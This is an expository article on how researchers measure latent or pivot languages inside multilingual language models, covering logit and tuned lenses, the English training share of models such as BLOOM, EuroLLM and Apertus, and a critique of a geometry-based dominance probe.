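# Latent language in balanced multilingual language models

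## What a latent language is and how it is measured

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most well-known models are trained on huge collections of mainly English text, yet they also work in other languages. This has led to the popular idea that a model given a French question translates it into English internally, works out the answer in English, and translates the answer back into French.

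A *latent language* is the language that a measurement assigns to a model's internal state partway through its computation. It may differ from the language of the prompt and from that of the answer. If it differs from both, and the model appears to pass through it between the prompt and the answer, it is a *pivot language*. Researchers do not observe a latent language directly. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) treat it as an estimate that depends on the kind of evidence a researcher takes from the model.

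The first careful evidence for an English pivot came from models whose training text was about 90% English. Balanced models, whose developers deliberately made the mix of languages more even (though seldom equal), can be used to test whether the pivot comes from that mix.

### From tokens to hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A common English word is usually a single token, while a word from a language that is rare in the training text tends to be split into several.

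The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. A stack of layers (32 in the smallest, 80 in the largest) then revises that vector step by step. Each layer adds a correction, which it computes from the vectors at the same position and at all earlier ones:

h_i^(j) = h_i^(j−1) + f_j(h_1^(j−1), …, h_i^(j−1))

Here h_i^(j) is the *hidden state* of the token at position i after layer j, and f_j is whatever function layer j has learned. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by an output matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, by raising e to each score and dividing by the total:

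p = softmax(W_U h)

Normally only the last layer's hidden state goes through this step. But each layer only adds to the vector, so the number of entries stays the same, and a researcher can put the hidden state from layer 20, for example, through the same formula (after the model's usual final rescaling). This method is called the *logit lens*. It dates from 2020, when a blogger tried it on GPT-2 and found that the decoded words moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer through the layers.

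The logit lens treats all the remaining layers as if they added nothing, an assumption that fails badly for some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the lens systematically favours certain tokens more than the model's final output does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family, Pythia, differed by 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM, one of the balanced models, the lens's top token was often the input token.

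Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, inserts a small learned correction before the output matrix:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. The model stays frozen, and training adjusts only A and b to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. This repairs most of the bias but creates a problem for studying latent languages. Suppose the hidden state halfway through the model is closest to the English word "flower" and the model then outputs the Chinese word for it. The tuned lens will learn to decode that hidden state as the Chinese word, which hides the English stage.

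So a logit lens may show English that is partly an artifact of the lens, and a tuned lens may hide English that is present. The two lenses do give different results on the same hidden states. A geometry probe, which identifies the language whose region of activation space a state lies in without decoding the state into words, gives different results from both.

### The Llama-2 result

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first experiment on the pivot idea. They tested Llama-2, whose training text is 89.70 per cent English, 0.17 per cent German and 0.13 per cent Chinese. The Chinese share still amounts to 2.6 billion of the two trillion training tokens.

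A decoded word does not always reveal its language ("an" is a word in English, French and German), so the researchers built prompts with one obvious next word that could belong to only one language. In the translation task, the model saw four French words, each with its Chinese translation, then a fifth French word with the translation missing. Given "fleur", it should produce "花". In a second task the model had to repeat a word, and in a third it had to supply the word missing from a definition. The researchers used Chinese because many of its words are single tokens. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with a single-token English translation and found 139. For each pair, such as "花" and "flower", they could use the lens to read the probability of both words at every layer. They ran the same tests in German, French and Russian with fewer words.

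On the "fleur" prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model ranked "花" highest at its last layer and "flower" highest at intermediate layers. The pattern held on average for translation and for the missing-word task at all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English word had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined while the Chinese word's slowly grew. The Chinese word's probability then rose sharply in about the last five layers. Mistral-7B, from a different developer, behaved the same way.

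For the largest model, translating into Chinese, the researchers divided the layers into three phases:

- In layers 1 to 40 the decoded distribution is close to uniform, with an entropy of about 14 bits where 15 would mean all 32,000 tokens were equally likely. No language dominates.
- In layers 41 to 70 the entropy falls to 1 or 2 bits and English dominates.
- In layers 71 to 80 the entropy stays low and Chinese takes over.

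Wendler and colleagues also measured token energy, which is how strongly a hidden state points towards the rows of the output matrix, relative to how strongly those rows point towards one another. It stayed at around 20 per cent until layer 70 and then rose to 30 per cent. Most of the hidden state in the English phase therefore points in directions unrelated to choosing the next token, and the lens picks up only the remainder. Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama-2 translates into English and back.

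They interpret the middle layers as a "concept space", where a hidden state represents the idea of a flower, along with the context and the language the answer should be in. They think this state is closer to "flower" than to "花" because the model was trained on much more English. They write that "the model's internal lingua franca is not English but concepts", and that these concepts are biased towards English.

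The low token energy is evidence against simple word-for-word translation through an intermediate language. It is less informative about what the rest of the hidden state contains, and the researchers acknowledge that they understand little about how the concept space is structured. The explanation by exposure is also still a conjecture, because every Llama-2 model was trained on the same mix of languages, so tests on Llama-2 alone can't show the effect of a different mix. The researchers proposed testing models with other mixes next.

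Any such test also has to account for the model's vocabulary. Chinese repetition was an exception to the pattern, as Chinese rose alongside English or ahead of it. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian. The researchers suspected that the detour through English shrinks when a language has whole-word tokens of its own. A model built for several languages usually has a vocabulary built for them too, so if its middle layers look less English than Llama-2's, the reason may be the training mix or the vocabulary.

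### Scoring a language

Outside the clean single-token case a researcher needs a rule for turning a decoded distribution into a score per language. The usual one works with the set of tokens that can begin the answer. For "flower" that set holds "flower", "flow", "fl", "f" and the like, with and without a leading space. For Chinese and Russian it also takes in the first token of the word's raw byte encoding, which a model may use when it has no token for the character. Call this set START(w), where w is the answer word in language ℓ. The score of the language is the total probability of the set, and dividing by the total over all candidate languages gives a distribution over languages:

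s(ℓ) = the sum of p(t) over every token t in START(w)

q(ℓ) = s(ℓ) / the sum of s over all candidate languages

All the numbers in this example are invented. The task is to translate the French word "neige" (snow) into Chinese. The candidate languages are English, Chinese and French, and the probabilities come from a logit lens at a middle layer.

| Candidate | Tokens that can begin the answer | s | q |
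|---|---|---|---|
| English, "snow" | "snow" with a space 0.30, without 0.22, "sn" 0.03, "s" 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Chinese, "雪" | "雪" 0.10, first byte of its encoding 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| French, "neige" | "neige" 0.01, "ne" 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

English scores highest, at 0.80, so by this probe the latent language of this hidden state is English. The *pivot rate* is the fraction of prompts whose latent language is not one of the task's own languages. This prompt counts towards it because the task's languages are French and Chinese. If 60 of 100 prompts counted, the pivot rate at that layer would be 0.6.

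The scores in the s column add up to 0.70, and the other 0.30 went to tokens that begin none of the three answers. If every probability in the table were divided by 100, the q column would not change. English would still have 0.80, even though more than 99 per cent of the probability would lie on unrelated words and the probe would have found almost nothing. Wendler and colleagues did not normalise, so their curves show directly when the answers receive this little probability. Bayazit and colleagues plot the raw sums and normalise only for summary measures such as the pivot rate. A normalised share is hard to interpret without the raw sum, especially in the early and middle layers, where raw sums can be tiny.

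Related words also complicate the measurement. French "photographier" and English "photograph" can begin with the same token, so a probe cannot distinguish them by that token. Wendler and colleagues excluded such words. Bayazit and colleagues kept examples where the English and target words share a beginning. The shared token then adds to both scores, so English will look somewhat stronger when the target language is French than when it is Chinese.

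Other researchers have adapted the rule to their languages. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studied Japanese and Chinese, which share many characters, so the first token may not distinguish them. The researchers chose word pairs that the two languages write differently (principle is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese) and scored the whole word. At a given layer, they took the probability of the first token, fed that token in, took the probability of the second token at the same layer, and multiplied the two probabilities.

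Another method is to measure the probability of a language's typical words rather than that of the answer. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) adds up the probability of English function words (small grammatical words). When a model translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, this total was 0.012 at layer 16, peaked at 0.47 at layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. The rise and fall is much like that in Llama-2, but because English was the input language, it is not evidence of a pivot in the strict sense.

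### The semantic hub claim

If Llama-2's lean towards English comes from its training mix, a model trained mostly on another language should lean towards that one. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) generalises this idea, proposing that language models map different languages, code, images and sound into one shared space in the middle layers, where inputs with the same meaning lie close together whatever their form. It also proposes that the tokens of the dominant training language "scaffold" this space, meaning that a logit lens can partly decode it into that language.

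The evidence for these two claims differs. The test for a shared space compared the hidden states of English and Chinese sentences in 5,260 translation pairs, using cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point the same way. In the middle layers, the hidden states of translations were clearly more alike than those of randomly paired sentences in Llama-2, Llama-3, BLOOM and Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese.

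Latent language can be measured on ordinary text, where there is no known answer word, by scoring the tokens that the logit lens decodes. The score uses each token's frequency in a large corpus of each language and Bayes' rule to get the probability of each language given that token, then averages over the decoded tokens. Llama's middle layers scored as English when the model read Chinese, while Baichuan-2's scored closer to Chinese when it read English. This reversal is the best evidence here that the pivot language depends on the training text rather than on anything particular to English, although it comes from a single Chinese-dominated model.

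They also tried to show that the shared space affects what the model writes. They took the difference between the hidden states of "Good" and "Bad", added it to a middle layer while Llama-3 continued a Spanish or Chinese text, and measured the sentiment of the continuation. They describe steering in English as about as effective as steering in the language of the text, but the effects are small. The English "good" direction raised the average sentiment score of Spanish text from 0.143 to 0.159, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.026 across random seeds, and that of Chinese text from 0.178 to 0.179. Llama-2 showed a clearer effect with the English "bad" direction, which lowered the score of Spanish text from 0.144 to 0.097. For languages, then, the main evidence is the similarity of translations and the reversal in Baichuan-2.

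### Three possibilities for a balanced model

The semantic hub claim makes a definite prediction for a model with a dominant language. The prediction is much less clear when no language dominates, or when English is the largest language but makes up a third of the training text instead of nine-tenths. There are three main possibilities.

The model may still pass through a single pivot language, most likely the one with the largest share of the training data. A decoding probe, which is any probe that infers the latent language from decoded words, should then find the same language in the middle layers whether the prompt goes from Hindi to Finnish or from Chinese to Arabic. That language's raw scores should be substantial, as they were in Llama-2, and the target language should overtake it only near the final layer.

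**If a model has several pivots and the prompt determines which one it uses**, the probe should again find a clear winner in each hidden state, but the winner should differ between prompts. Zhong and colleagues reported something like this for LLM-jp, whose training text was half English and half Japanese. Its middle layers leaned towards Japanese when it had to produce Chinese, and towards English when it had to produce French. An average over all prompts can hide this completely. If half the prompts give Japanese 0.9 and English 0.1, and the other half give the reverse (invented numbers again), the average is 0.5 for each, the same as for a model whose hidden states are all even blends. The two cases can be distinguished only by looking at the winner for each prompt or breaking the results down by target language.

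The middle layers may be language-neutral, carrying meaning in a form that all the languages share and that lies closest to none of them. This is Wendler's concept space without the English bias, so it differs only in degree from a weak bias toward a single pivot language. It is harder to say what a decoding probe should show. The probe might give the answer word in several languages roughly equal probability, or it might decode nothing sensible until the target language appears in the last layers. Wu and colleagues found the second pattern in BLOOM. No language clearly led in its intermediate layers, and most of the closest tokens they inspected by hand were symbols with no clear meaning.

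Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable on BLOOM, so if it decodes no language from the middle layers, those layers may be language-neutral or the output matrix may just be unable to decode them. Normalising the probabilities across languages can also mislead, because it makes one language look dominant even when all of them have almost no probability. A finding of neutrality therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on decoding. The similarity between BLOOM's states for translated sentences is such evidence, because it shows that the states have something in common across the two languages even where the lens can't read out any words.

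Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see what it causes. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) uses one prompt that asks for the Italian translation of a German word and another that asks for the Chinese translation of a French word with a different meaning. The experimenters copy the hidden state of the last token from the first run into the second, at one layer after another. If the model then produces the first prompt's concept in Italian, the copied state carried both the concept and the language. If it produces that concept in Chinese, the state carried the concept, and the language came from elsewhere in the second run. The paper concludes that language-agnostic concept representations exist. But a state can carry a concept independently of the output language and still lie nearer to the English word for it than to the word in any other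 language, so a successful patch does not by itself distinguish a language-neutral concept space from one biased toward English.

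## How much English the balanced models were trained on

Wendler and colleagues suspected that Llama-2's middle layers lean towards English because about 90 per cent of its training text was English. Researchers can test this with a balanced model only if they know how much English it was trained on. Cohere has not published the pretraining mix of Aya-23, while the Swiss team behind Apertus lists its datasets with a token count for each. Only LLM-jp, which has just two main languages, was trained on close to equal shares of each.

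| Model | Languages | English share | Second-largest language | Code | Training tokens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 46 | 30% of bytes | Simplified Chinese, 16% | 11% | about 350 billion | shares in tokens |
| mGPT | 61 | – | – | – | 400 billion | exact share of any language |
| Aya-23 | 23 | – | – | – | – | the whole pretraining mix |
| LLM-jp | 2 | about 50% | Japanese, about 50% | – | – | code and totals depend on the corpus version |
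| EuroLLM-9B | 35 | 48% | – | 5%, with maths | about 4 trillion | exact shares of the other 34 languages |
| Apertus | 1,811 | 56% | Russian, about 5% | 4% | 15 trillion | shares of single languages in tokens |

A dash means there is no single figure for that share or total. The percentages for EuroLLM-9B and Apertus are averages over the whole of training, calculated from the developers' figures for each stage.

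### Where the figures come from

BigScience, an open collaboration, trained BLOOM on a corpus called ROOTS. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that English makes up 485 of the corpus's 1,614 gigabytes, Simplified Chinese 261, French 208 and Spanish 175. Together, these four languages account for 70 per cent. The 21 Niger-Congo languages, nearly half of the natural languages listed, share 0.4 gigabytes, or about 0.03 per cent. Code takes up another 175 gigabytes, and *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) includes the 13 programming languages in its count of 59.

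Bytes are an imperfect measure of tokens. The usual text encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters, and the tokenizer splits each language differently. BLOOM's English share in tokens may therefore be somewhat above or below 30 per cent.

The choice of languages also depended on who took part. BigScience began with eight of the world's largest languages by number of speakers, then expanded from Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and from Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three fluent participants could then add another language if they agreed to help select its sources. *BLOOM+1* (2022) lists German and Russian as unsupported. Wendler and colleagues used both to test Llama-2, so some of those tests do not carry over to BLOOM.

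mGPT has a similar gap. Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues (2022), in *mGPT*, describe 488 billion characters of text from Wikipedia and a cleaned web crawl. They picked languages from 25 families, including small languages of Russia, but Chinese is not on their list. They show the number of tokens per language only as bars on a logarithmic scale, where a small difference in height can stand for a large difference in text. The chart shows that the languages differ in size but gives no usable English share.

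Zhong and colleagues are the source for LLM-jp's half-and-half split. The project built more than one corpus, so any finding about "LLM-jp" needs a version number. The acknowledgements in *LLM-jp* (2024) credit one group with the first version and another with a Japanese web crawl used in the second.

The EuroLLM project set out to cover the 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others. Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *EuroLLM-9B*, report a mix that changed during training:

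| Phase | Tokens | English | Code and maths | The other 34 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 billion | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 2 | 400 billion | 32.5% | 7% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 40 billion | 32.5% | 23% | 44.5% |

The flatter mix of the second phase covers only about a tenth of the tokens, so it hardly moves the average:

(3,600 × 0.50 + 400 × 0.325 + 40 × 0.325) / 4,040 ≈ 0.48

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that about 40 per cent of the model's pretraining data is non-English. The rest includes code and maths as well as English. If the model drew on each dataset in proportion to its listed size, English text made up between 54 and 58 per cent of each of the five training stages and 56 per cent overall. The non-English data comes almost entirely from a web collection called FineWeb-2, in which 13.3 per cent of the documents are Russian and 12.7 per cent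 are Chinese. If the Russian documents are of average length, Russian makes up about 5 per cent of all training text.

Two releases from 2026 add little information. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a larger model trained on a revised version of the same data, again about 4 trillion tokens. The revisions it describes were to quality, such as stricter tiers of web text and a new maths dataset. The developers also added 60 billion tokens of books and code, about 1.5 per cent of the total. Cohere's newer model, Tiny Aya, is separate from Aya-23, so its training mix could not show how much English Aya-23 was trained on.

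### English against an equal share

If 46 languages had equal shares, each would have 1/46 of the text, or about 2.2 per cent. BLOOM's English has 30 per cent, roughly 14 times as much. Leaving out the code raises English to 34 per cent and the multiple to between 15 and 16. In general the multiple is the English share times the number of languages:

- BLOOM: 0.30 × 46 ≈ 14
- EuroLLM-9B: 0.48 × 35 ≈ 17
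- Apertus: 0.56 × 1,811 ≈ 1,000

The figure for Apertus is high mostly because so many languages are counted. The roughly 1,770 FineWeb-2 languages outside the 40 largest hold 2.4 per cent of that dataset's documents, or about 1 per cent of Apertus's training data. Leaving them out would barely change the training text, but it would reduce the count to 41 languages and the multiple to 23. Comparing English with an equal share is useful for showing how far from balanced these models are, but it is a poor way to rank them.

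Comparing English with the next most common language avoids this problem. The ratio of English text to text in that language is about 1 for LLM-jp, 1.9 for BLOOM and about 11 for Apertus. For Llama-2, where the next language is German, it is more than 500. By this measure BLOOM is much more balanced than Apertus, whose developers evened out the split between English and all other languages combined but kept the other languages in the proportions they found on the web.

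The share of English in training affects what each model can be used to test. English still dominates the training data of EuroLLM and Apertus, so an English pivot in either, even one weaker than Llama-2's, would fit the explanation that the pivot comes from training exposure. English has only a small lead in BLOOM's data, so a strong English pivot there would be more surprising. LLM-jp is the only one of the six models whose training shares give no reason to expect a pivot through one language rather than another.

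### How developers flatten a mix

The most direct method is a quota, where the developers decide in advance what fraction of the tokens each language gets. *EuroLLM* (2024), the report on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that preceded EuroLLM-9B, describes using a scaling law for this. The law predicts a model's error L on a language from the model's size N and the language's share p:

L(N, p) = f(p) · β · N^(−α) + L∞

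f(p) = p + c₁ · p^c₂ · (1 − p)^c₃

Developers train small models on different mixes of languages, fit the constants, and use the formula to estimate how much worse a larger model would perform in a language if that language's share of the training data shrank. When p = 1, f(p) is 1 and the formula describes a model trained on that language alone.

Martins and colleagues also compared mixes directly by training the smaller model on 80 billion tokens with English at 48, 40 or 32.5 per cent and testing it in 11 European languages. The 32.5 per cent mix did best on two of three benchmarks, with a clear lead on general knowledge, and they adopted it for the second phase. They didn't test anything below 32.5 per cent, so a lower share might have done even better. They kept English at half in the first phase because most web text and most high-quality text is in English. They divided the rest according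 to how much text each language had left after filtering, which limits a language's share unless the model trains on the same text again.

Upsampling a language means training on its text more than once. The web text collected for XGLM, a 30-language model, had six times as many tokens in English as in the next largest language. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes upsampling the medium and small languages to train the model. For Teuken-7B, a European model, *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) reports downsampling English and upsampling every other language.

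Upsampling can only repeat the text a language already has. An equal split of the natural-language text in BLOOM's corpus would give each language about 31 gigabytes, but only seven languages have that much. Yoruba has 0.09 gigabytes, so the model would have to train on the same Yoruba text about 350 times to reach an equal share. Shliazhko and colleagues point to a related weakness in mGPT, whose training text in some small languages is mostly Wikipedia articles on a limited range of topics.

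Filtering can also change the balance, because developers can discard more of a language they have plenty of. For the first phase of EuroLLM-9B, Martins and colleagues kept English web pages only if a classifier had scored them above 2 for educational value. For the other languages, they had to train their own classifier on translations of English pages that already had scores. Hernández-Cano and colleagues filtered for quality in only 20 languages, because the amount of available text drops quickly beyond those. They sampled the remaining languages at a matching rate, so this filter did not change the proportions. Removing sites that had opted out of AI training did shift them slightly, because English lost about 8 per cent of its tokens and the other languages about 4 per cent.

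Parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations, gives small languages more material and helps a model connect languages. EuroLLM's developers set it at 20 per cent of each language's data after finding diminishing returns between 25 and 37.5 per cent. Every pair has English on one side. If the developers count these pairs towards the other language's quota, about a tenth of each quota is English, and the English share in the first phase is closer to 54 per cent than 50. The pairs also train the model directly to translate into and out of English, which could encourage an English pivot whatever the overall shares are. Apertus was trained on far less parallel text, about 0.7 per cent of its last stage.

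### Instruction tuning has its own mix

Pretraining teaches a model to predict ordinary text. Developers then usually instruction-tune the model on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. The languages used in instruction tuning can differ from those used in pretraining.

Much of Aya's multilingual data was used in the second step, instruction tuning. *Aya Model* (2024) describes the training of an earlier model, Aya-101, on 203 million instruction examples in 101 languages, 51 of them with few resources. Volunteers around the world wrote about 200,000 of these examples in their own languages for the Aya Dataset. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), the Aya team limited Aya-23 to 23 languages after finding that adding so many hurt performance. These details don't show how much English was in the underlying model's pretraining data.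 A probe of Aya-23's middle layers therefore measures the combined effect of multilingual instruction data and an unknown pretraining mix.

In some other projects, the language mix changed between pretraining and instruction tuning. The instruction data for EuroLLM-22B is 60 per cent English, 20 per cent other languages and 20 per cent code, maths and science, which makes it less balanced than the pretraining text. Apertus's developers left their corpus of Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, out of pretraining but used 46,923 Romansh examples in instruction tuning. By contrast, the instruction data for BLOOMZ, BigScience's tuned version of BLOOM, closely follows the language distribution of the pretraining corpus, ROOTS.

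### Why accuracy is a poor substitute

Evidence from mGPT, whose developers knew its training mix, suggests that a model's performance in each language is not a reliable way to estimate an unpublished mix. Shliazhko and colleagues compared the number of documents in each language with the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text in that language, and found no statistically significant correlation at either model size (p = 0.137 and 0.307).

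Two results from EuroLLM are further reasons to doubt that a model's language mix can be inferred from its benchmark scores. During the third phase of pretraining, the combined share of the non-English languages fell from 60.5 to 44.5 per cent, yet average scores across 11 European languages rose faster than before on two of three benchmarks. The developers were also lowering the learning rate and using better data in that phase, which probably explains much of the rise. In 2026 they gave the 9-billion-parameter model new instruction data and a longer context window. Its score on a general-knowledge benchmark in the EU languages rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its score on a commonsense benchmark fell from 55.5 to 49.9. The pretraining was nearly the same for both versions, so estimates of the language mix based on those scores would have differed between them.

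Martins and colleagues report that Aya-23 scored lower than Llama-3.1-8B on all six of their benchmarks, averaged over the EU languages (45.4 against 55.5 on general knowledge), although they describe the Llama models as focused mainly on English and a few other large languages. Part of the gap comes from coverage, since Aya-23 supports only 23 languages, including Hindi, and so can't support all 24 EU languages. Part may come from the amount of training text, because a small share of a very large corpus can contain more French or Polish than a large share of a small one, but the scores don't separate these causes.

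How balanced Tiny Aya appears can depend heavily on the test. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy is strongly skewed towards the languages with the most resources. On a reading-comprehension benchmark in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), however, Tiny Aya scores 74.4 in English and 71.2 in Russian, a gap of 3 points, while Llama-3.2-3B scores 83.6 and 70.1, a gap of more than 13. Tiny Aya's smaller gap comes mostly from its lower English score, so it may not mean that the model is more balanced.

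## BLOOM and mGPT: where the hidden states lie

The natural next step would be to rerun the Llama-2 experiment on BLOOM, whose training data has a third of Llama-2's share of English. But Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often just returns the input token in the smallest BLOOM (560 million parameters). If a researcher gives this model a Chinese prompt and decodes Chinese words from layer 10, they can't tell whether the model works in Chinese at that layer or the lens is just returning the prompt.

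Belrose and colleagues suggest two reasons the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM. If the layers that the lens skips add a large amount on average, the output matrix receives a vector unlike those it was trained on. The directions that carry information also change from layer to layer, so a matrix trained for the last layer can decode earlier layers incorrectly. A tuned lens corrects for both and predicts BLOOM's output much better. But BLOOM has no public validation text, so they trained its tuned lens on the Pile, a mostly English collection. This makes the lens poorly suited to testing whether the latent language of the middle layers is English.

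*Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Shani and Basirat, 2025) uses a geometry probe, without decoding, to test whether the hidden states for one language lie in a region that belongs to another. It applies the probe to BLOOM-1.7B and mGPT-1.3B, which both have 24 layers.

### How the geometry probe works

Shani and Basirat took the first 100 sentences in nine languages from a set of treebanks (collections of grammatically annotated sentences) that contains the same sentences in many languages. Both models were trained on seven of the nine: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish. Neither model was trained on the other two, Czech and Icelandic. Because the seven had to be common to both models, they don't include Chinese, the second-largest language in BLOOM's corpus, or Russian, which is prominent in mGPT's.

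They repeat the same procedure at every layer:

1. Run each sentence through the model and collect the hidden states. If the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, average their states, so that each word has one vector.
2. Pool the vectors from all nine languages and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Keep as many directions as it takes to cover 98 per cent of the variance.
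3. For each language L, compute the mean μ_L and covariance Σ_L of its vectors. These define a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that stands for the language's region at that layer.
4. For each word vector h, compute the probability that it came from the cloud of language T.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. Each language starts with the same weight, 1/9, so the weights cancel:

P(T | h) = N(h; μ_T, Σ_T) / the sum of N(h; μ_L, Σ_L) over all nine languages

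Here N(h; μ, Σ) is the density of a cloud at the point h. Averaging over the n words of a source language S shows how far the cloud of T covers that language's words:

P(T | S) = (1/n) × the sum of P(T | h_j) over the n words of S

The *dominance score* of T is the average of this over the eight other languages:

D(T) = (1/8) × the sum of P(T | S) over the eight languages other than T

Shani and Basirat reason that if English mediated the others, their words would fall inside the English cloud and D(English) would be high.

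### The scores

The hidden states of different languages barely overlap in the outer layers. In BLOOM's layers 1 to 4 and 19 to 24, no language has a dominance score above 0.01. The hidden states overlap in layers 5 to 18 of BLOOM and layers 3 to 14 of mGPT, where the scores jump to about 0.1 and stay nearly constant.

Shani and Basirat also assigned every word to its most probable cloud and tabulated the results for the overlapping layers. The table below gives the dominance scores at layer 10, and the average share of the other eight languages' words assigned to each language's cloud, calculated from their results.

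| Language | BLOOM, score | BLOOM, words received | mGPT, score | mGPT, words received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.10 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 2.4% |
| English | 0.10 | 2.1% | 0.10 | 3.2% |
| French | 0.11 | 14.9% | 0.12 | 10.7% |
| Hindi | 0.13 | 25.4% | 0.15 | 22.6% |
| Indonesian | 0.09 | 0.6% | 0.10 | 1.1% |
| Portuguese | 0.12 | 0.8% | 0.12 | 5.4% |
| Spanish | 0.11 | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.5% |
| Czech (untrained) | 0.07 | 1.9% | 0.08 | 0.3% |
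| Icelandic (untrained) | 0.07 | 5.2% | 0.07 | 1.9% |

English does not stand out in either model. In BLOOM it receives between 1.2 and 2.6 per cent of each other language's words, while French receives up to 26.5 per cent and Hindi up to 35.2 per cent. Shani and Basirat conclude that no language dominates and that the middle layers form a shared space. They take a score of 0.1 to mean that each language dominates only about 10 per cent of the others' words.

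They also describe the misassigned words as spread across all languages, which doesn't fit their numbers for BLOOM. Of the Arabic words assigned to the wrong cloud, 91 per cent land in French or Hindi, as do 95 per cent of the misassigned English words.

### What a score of 0.1 means

If the nine clouds coincided exactly, every word would have a probability of 1/9 under each of them, and every language would have a dominance score of 0.11. If the clouds were completely separate, every score would be 0. BLOOM's scores are therefore close to those of a probe that could not tell the languages apart.

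A score of 0.1 also doesn't imply weak dominance, because there are eight other languages. BLOOM's nine scores at layer 10 add up to 0.90. Multiplying this sum by 8/9 gives 0.80, the average probability that a word has under all the foreign clouds together, which leaves only 0.20 for the word's own language.

The numbers fit even better with a simple model in which the seven trained languages are completely mixed with one another, the two untrained languages, Czech and Icelandic, are completely mixed with each other, and the two groups never overlap. A trained language would then score (6 × 1/7) / 8 ≈ 0.11, and an untrained one (1 × 1/2) / 8 ≈ 0.06. The actual scores at layer 10 are 0.09 to 0.13 for the trained languages and 0.07 for the untrained ones. The assignments are also consistent with this model, since 37 per cent of BLOOM's Czech words land in the Icelandic cloud and fewer than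 2 per cent in the English one. So the probe found that the languages BLOOM had learned were thoroughly mixed, and that the two it had not learned were separate from them.

On average, the tabulation puts 55 per cent of words in their own language's cloud, which seems to contradict this. Shani and Basirat describe it as covering layers 5 to 18, but the numbers look more like an average over all 24 layers. Ten of the 24 layers separate the languages almost perfectly, which alone would put 41.7 per cent of each language's words in the right cloud. The figures for Arabic, English, Spanish, Indonesian and Portuguese are all between 41.0 and 43.7 per cent. If this reading is right, only about 22 per cent of words land in their own cloud in the overlapping layers, which agrees with the dominance scores. English would still receive less than 5 per cent of any other language's words.

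Thorough mixing doesn't rule out an English pivot. If BLOOM converted everything into English by layer 10, Hindi words would lie where English words lie. The Hindi cloud would lie there too, because the probe fits it to Hindi words at that layer. All the clouds would then coincide and every language would score 0.11, just as they would if the languages met in a language-neutral space. The probe could single out English only if the English cloud were broader than the others or covered them asymmetrically.

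### The directions the probe discards

The second step, the reduction by PCA, also has a problem. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran a version of this probe and three other measures on 21 models. In every BLOOM model they tested with at least a billion parameters, the 98 per cent rule kept only two directions, the minimum the procedure allows, at the layer where the languages overlapped most. By comparison, a hidden state in BLOOM-1.7B has 2,048 entries.

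This happens because the hidden states are *anisotropic*: they lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. In BLOOM-7.1B, randomly chosen pairs of hidden states have an average cosine similarity of 0.95, and a couple of directions account for nearly all the variance. These directions need not be related to language.

Holmström and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a sentence's language, first from the directions the probe keeps and then from those it discards. In layers 7 to 19 of BLOOM-7.1B, its accuracy was no better than chance (one in ten) with the kept directions and 96 to 99 per cent with the discarded ones. The languages are therefore easy to tell apart in these layers, but only from information the probe discards.

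They criticize a related score, the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own, which reaches 0.79 in BLOOM-7.1B. They point out that the dominance score measures something different, but Shani and Basirat compute both scores in the same reduced space, so the objection applies to both. English's dominance score of 0.1 in BLOOM's middle layers shows only that English is not special in two directions, and the score does not measure the other two thousand.

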